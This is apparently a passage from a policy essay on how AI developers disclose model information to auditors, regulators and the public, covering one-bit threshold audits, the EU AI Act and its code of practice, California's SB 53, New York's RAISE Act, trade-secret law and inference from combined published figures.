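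In the check, neutrons pass through the object to a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host country secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a real warhead would bring the total to about 1,000. Where a real warhead would add 300, for example, the host loads 700. If the object is genuine, the inspector therefore sees a flat pattern that reveals nothing about the design. The inspector also decides at random which detectors to use on the object and which on the accepted warhead, so a host that loaded false counts to disguise a fake would run a high risk of spoiling the reading for the accepted warhead.

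The closest equivalent for AI is checking that the model on sale is the one the auditor tested. Comparing fingerprints of the two sets of weights shows whether they match and reveals nothing else about the model. Everyone expects a match, so finding one gives a competitor no new information.

A safety threshold is different because the answer isn't known in advance. If an auditor asks whether Model M completes fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, a "no" reveals that it completes at least 20%, which is the fact the developer would most likely want to keep private. Liang and colleagues' auditor accepts or rejects a model based on whether its score falls in a set range, but still sees the score. A proof that the score lies in the range, without revealing the score, would reduce the release to one bit.

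A one-bit answer is a small leak only if the auditor can't keep changing the threshold, because nine well-chosen thresholds are enough to find an exact score out of 500. Dwork and colleagues describe a stricter system, SparseValidate, which limits both the number of yes-or-no questions and the number of "yes" answers. With 100 questions and at most three "yes" answers, there are about 167,000 possible sets of answers, so the leak is at most about 17 bits instead of 100.

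With only a pass or fail result, the auditor can't see how far the score was from the limit. If the limit is 50% on a 500-question test of dangerous knowledge, a model that scores 5% and one that scores 49% both pass, though the second is far more worrying. Chance can also change the result when a model is near the limit, since one with a true rate of 49% would reach 50% on about a third of such tests.

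The choice of test also affects what the single bit reveals. If the pass mark were 72% on Li's factual questions, a competitor could infer from the result roughly whether Model M has more than a trillion parameters. The result of a hacking test would reveal much less about its size, because hacking skills depend more on how the developer trained the model.

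## What must developers disclose, and what may they withhold?

A developer can choose between publishing a score, a band or a bare pass only where the law allows it. The European Union, California and New York have passed disclosure rules for the most powerful models. These rules require developers to disclose more to the government than to the public, and none requires them to publish a benchmark score or a parameter count.

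| Rules | What the public gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the training data and sometimes of the risk assessment | On request, size and training compute; under the code, all evaluation results relevant to major risks |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports |
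| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost the same as in California | Almost the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The documentation includes the model's architecture, parameter count and training compute, so the developer of Model M would have to tell the AI Office, if asked, that the model has a trillion parameters. Companies that build products on Model M should also receive its parameter count, although the Act lets the developer protect trade secrets when informing them.

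The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has this risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and document the results.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is voluntary for developers of these general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives the details. A developer that signs it must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The developer can't redact this report unless national security law requires it. The report contains every evaluation result that bears on systemic risk and, for each test, an explanation of how the developer ran and scored it and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and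 outputs.

Random sampling stops the developer from picking flattering examples, but five samples is very few. If Model M gives a dangerous answer to 2% of the questions in a test, five samples will include none of those answers about 90% of the time. With 100 samples, that chance falls to 13%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should do so routinely.

Developers disclose much less to the public. They publish a summary of the report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The code doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed.

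*Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act requires officials to protect the confidential information they receive. They can request only data that is "strictly necessary", and they must delete it once they no longer need it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article lets companies use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators. The wording only partly supports this. It gives developers no right to refuse a request, but they could delay one by disputing whether the data is strictly necessary.

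The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if a developer's documents are insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, and a developer that refuses access can be fined. The law firm CMS reported that the draft procedures covered access through APIs as well as access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the final procedures took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun eight days earlier, so there has been little time to see how it will use them.

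The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, left the documentation duties for general-purpose models and the confidentiality article unchanged. It removed the Commission's power to approve the code of practice through a binding legal act, and its preamble states that following such a code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a larger change, which makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect the developer's premises and copy its records, but must respect business secrets when it publishes its decisions.

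### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any used for reinforcement learning. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

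A summary can leave out every score. If the framework sets a limit of 50% on a hacking test, the developer could report only that Model M scored below the limit. Readers would then learn very little about how dangerous the model is. The law requires a statement about outside evaluation but not the evaluation itself, so the developer could also report that no outside evaluator was involved.

Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. Developers must also report any critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law.

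New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's publication section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is nearly identical to California's. The amending bill, the State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the confidential reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and the office can share reports with other government bodies.

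Both states let developers redact only what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without causing the harm the redaction is meant to prevent. It must also keep the full text for five years.

Developers can redact information without prior approval. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction hides something the public should have seen. The five-year rule preserves the evidence but gives nobody a routine right to inspect it.

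The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to read the unredacted documents and report on whether the redactions were lawful. The developer would choose and pay the verifier, but the payment couldn't depend on the findings. From 2029, the verifier would also need state accreditation. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included yearly audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't include them.

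Even an honest explanation of a redaction can reveal something about the information removed. If Model M's developer publishes 19 results and removes the score on a biology test "to protect public safety", readers will suspect that the score was high. The developer could avoid this by removing the biology score from every report, whether it was high or low. Readers would then learn nothing from its absence, but they also wouldn't be reassured when the score was low.

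### When is a score a trade secret?

The two state laws let developers redact trade secrets but do not define the term, so general trade-secret law applies. The EU's directive on trade secrets and US federal law use similar tests. The information must not be widely known or easy to obtain, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

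Model M's parameter count would probably qualify as a trade secret if the developer has told only people who are bound to keep it confidential. A competitor could use the number to estimate what the model costs to run.

A score is harder to classify. Anyone with an API account can run a public benchmark on Model M, so its developer would struggle to show that the result was secret. The developer would have a stronger case if the model were unreleased or the questions were private. It might want to hide a result because it is embarrassing, but embarrassment alone is a weak argument that the result has commercial value.

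A company that publishes a trade secret, or reveals it to people with no duty to protect it, loses its property right in that information. The US Supreme Court explained this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data. But Monsanto had given its data to a regulator, and the court held that the government might have to pay compensation if it disclosed data it had received under a legal promise of confidentiality. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't lose its trade secrets by sending them to the AI Office.

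A developer that publishes one number can still protect its other numbers as trade secrets. When OpenAI published its loss figures, it could no longer treat them as secret, but it could still protect the training methods behind them. If Model M's developer publishes a factual score and a competitor uses it to estimate the model's size to within a factor of three, the exact parameter count is still a trade secret.

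The developer would have no claim against the competitor for making that estimate. Trade-secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it generally allows people to study information and products they obtained lawfully. The terms of an API account might forbid some kinds of testing, but they don't bind someone who only reads the published table. A developer that wants to prevent the estimate therefore has to withhold the score.

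### What evaluators see and what they publish

An outside evaluator can learn much more than it is free to publish. In a well-documented case, METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and gave it background information, partly as answers to a checklist. METR then published its findings, including an estimate that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

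METR also disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text because METR had received sensitive information. It added that this wasn't true of its other published reports. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could have removed something, but not whether it did.

In AVERI's pilot with Google, the evaluator couldn't inspect some of the code. Its own conclusion may be wrong as a result. A restriction on what an evaluator can publish causes a different problem, because outsiders have to take its conclusion on trust even if it is sound.

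The EU's code provides for outside evaluators to control the publication of their findings, but it also respects existing confidentiality agreements, so a developer could still insist on approving a report. Evaluators can also tell the regulator, the AI Office, directly what access and resources they had, and the AI Office can compare this with what the developer claims.

### How much should an auditor see?

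Developers resist wider access because it could help competitors and attackers. The concern about attackers is stronger because a Model Report describes a developer's test results, security measures and plans for the next six months. An attacker who broke into the AI Office could steal this information about many companies at once.

The AI Office should respond to the security risk by protecting its files better, or by reading the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises. The risk doesn't justify leaving the regulator uninformed. The commercial argument for withholding information is weaker, since the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published seem to have given competitors only a rough idea of how the companies made progress. But those companies chose what to publish, and a regulator might ask for something more valuable.

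Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send prompts may miss an ability that would appear after a little extra training. With access to the model's weights, the auditor could do that training, or calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to get past the safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose secure facilities and legal duties to limit leaks.

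A developer could reply that many audits don't need any of this. The auditor in the toxic-comment experiment didn't see the model's weights, but knew exactly what to measure. Showing that Model M can't help someone build a weapon is much harder, because the auditor has to consider every method an attacker might try. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument for that kind of audit.

Internal documents may be the best thing for developers to disclose first. An auditor can learn things from them that no number of prompts would reveal, such as whether the developer trained the model on the test questions. The documents are also much less useful than weights to someone who wants a copy of the model.

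Another approach is to give each audience a different level of access. The proposal to make per-question results standard does this, and so does the EU's code, under which the AI Office receives an unredacted report and everyone else receives a summary.

The main objection to graded access is that people at the lower levels have to trust those above them. If the AI Office says nothing about Model M, the public can't tell whether it found no problem or never looked. Regulators and evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing a short standard statement with every review. In it, they would list what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and who approved the text, and say whether anything removed would change a reader's conclusion. Such a statement would reveal almost nothing about the model. METR's note on GPT-5 included some of this information.

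### Checking figures in combination

None of these rules requires anyone to check what a set of figures reveals in combination. Under the American laws, the test is whether a redaction in a particular document is necessary, and under the EU's code it is whether a summary contains sensitive information. Statistical agencies learned long ago that checking each document separately isn't enough.

Suppose Model M's developer publishes the results of 20 hacking tests, redacts one score, and gives the average of all 20 as 31.0%. The 19 visible scores add up to 572 and all 20 must add up to about 620, so the missing score is 48%, give or take a point. A statistical agency would also hide the average or a second score. SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from doing the same, since the developer could argue that removing the average is necessary to protect the hidden score, but the law doesn't require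 it to check for this problem.

Readers can also learn more about a model by comparing documents from different dates. California's law requires large developers to publish any important change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification. If Model M passes when the limit is 50%, and passes again after the developer lowers the limit to 40%, readers know that it scores below 40%. If the developer raises the limit shortly before releasing a new model, readers will suspect that the model would have failed under the old limit.

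Publishing a transparency report can also reveal information about a model's training compute, because SB 53 requires one only for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. If a developer published a report for Model M but not for its other models, readers could infer that only Model M exceeded that threshold. Sam McCandlish chose to disclose similar information in his statement about Anthropic's training compute. A developer can prevent the inference by publishing the same kind of report for every model.

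The states' own summaries come closest to needing a check on what their figures reveal when combined with other information. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on safety incidents from 2027, and New York's office from 2028. Both reports must give only anonymised incident totals and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets. Only a few companies are large enough to appear in them. If California reports three incidents and one developer knows that two were its own, it can work out that its competitors had one between them. Officials can't judge what a total reveals without considering what its readers already know, but neither law tells them to do this or sets a minimum count.

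New York's proposed verifiers would be well placed to run a combined check, because they would see the unredacted documents and everything the developer had sent to the state, but the bill requires them to check only whether the redactions follow the existing rules. In the EU, the AI Office would have most of the information needed for a combined check, but its duty to delete data could make it harder to compare new figures with old ones.

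A combined check could also become an excuse for secrecy. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had taken part in a secret research programme. The Court accepted that a foreign intelligence service could piece together harmless-looking details. Model M's developer could make the same argument about almost any score, since most benchmarks correlate with something the developer wants to hide.

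The developer should therefore have to show that the new score would improve estimates of the model's size. It knows the true size, so it can run the best available estimation method on everything already public, then repeat the calculation with the new score included. If the second estimate is no closer to a trillion parameters or no more precise, the developer can't use size as a reason to redact the score. The Census Bureau did something similar when it attacked its own tables and compared the results with guessing. An AI developer could do this with far fewer resources, and a regulator could ask to see the result before accepting the redaction.
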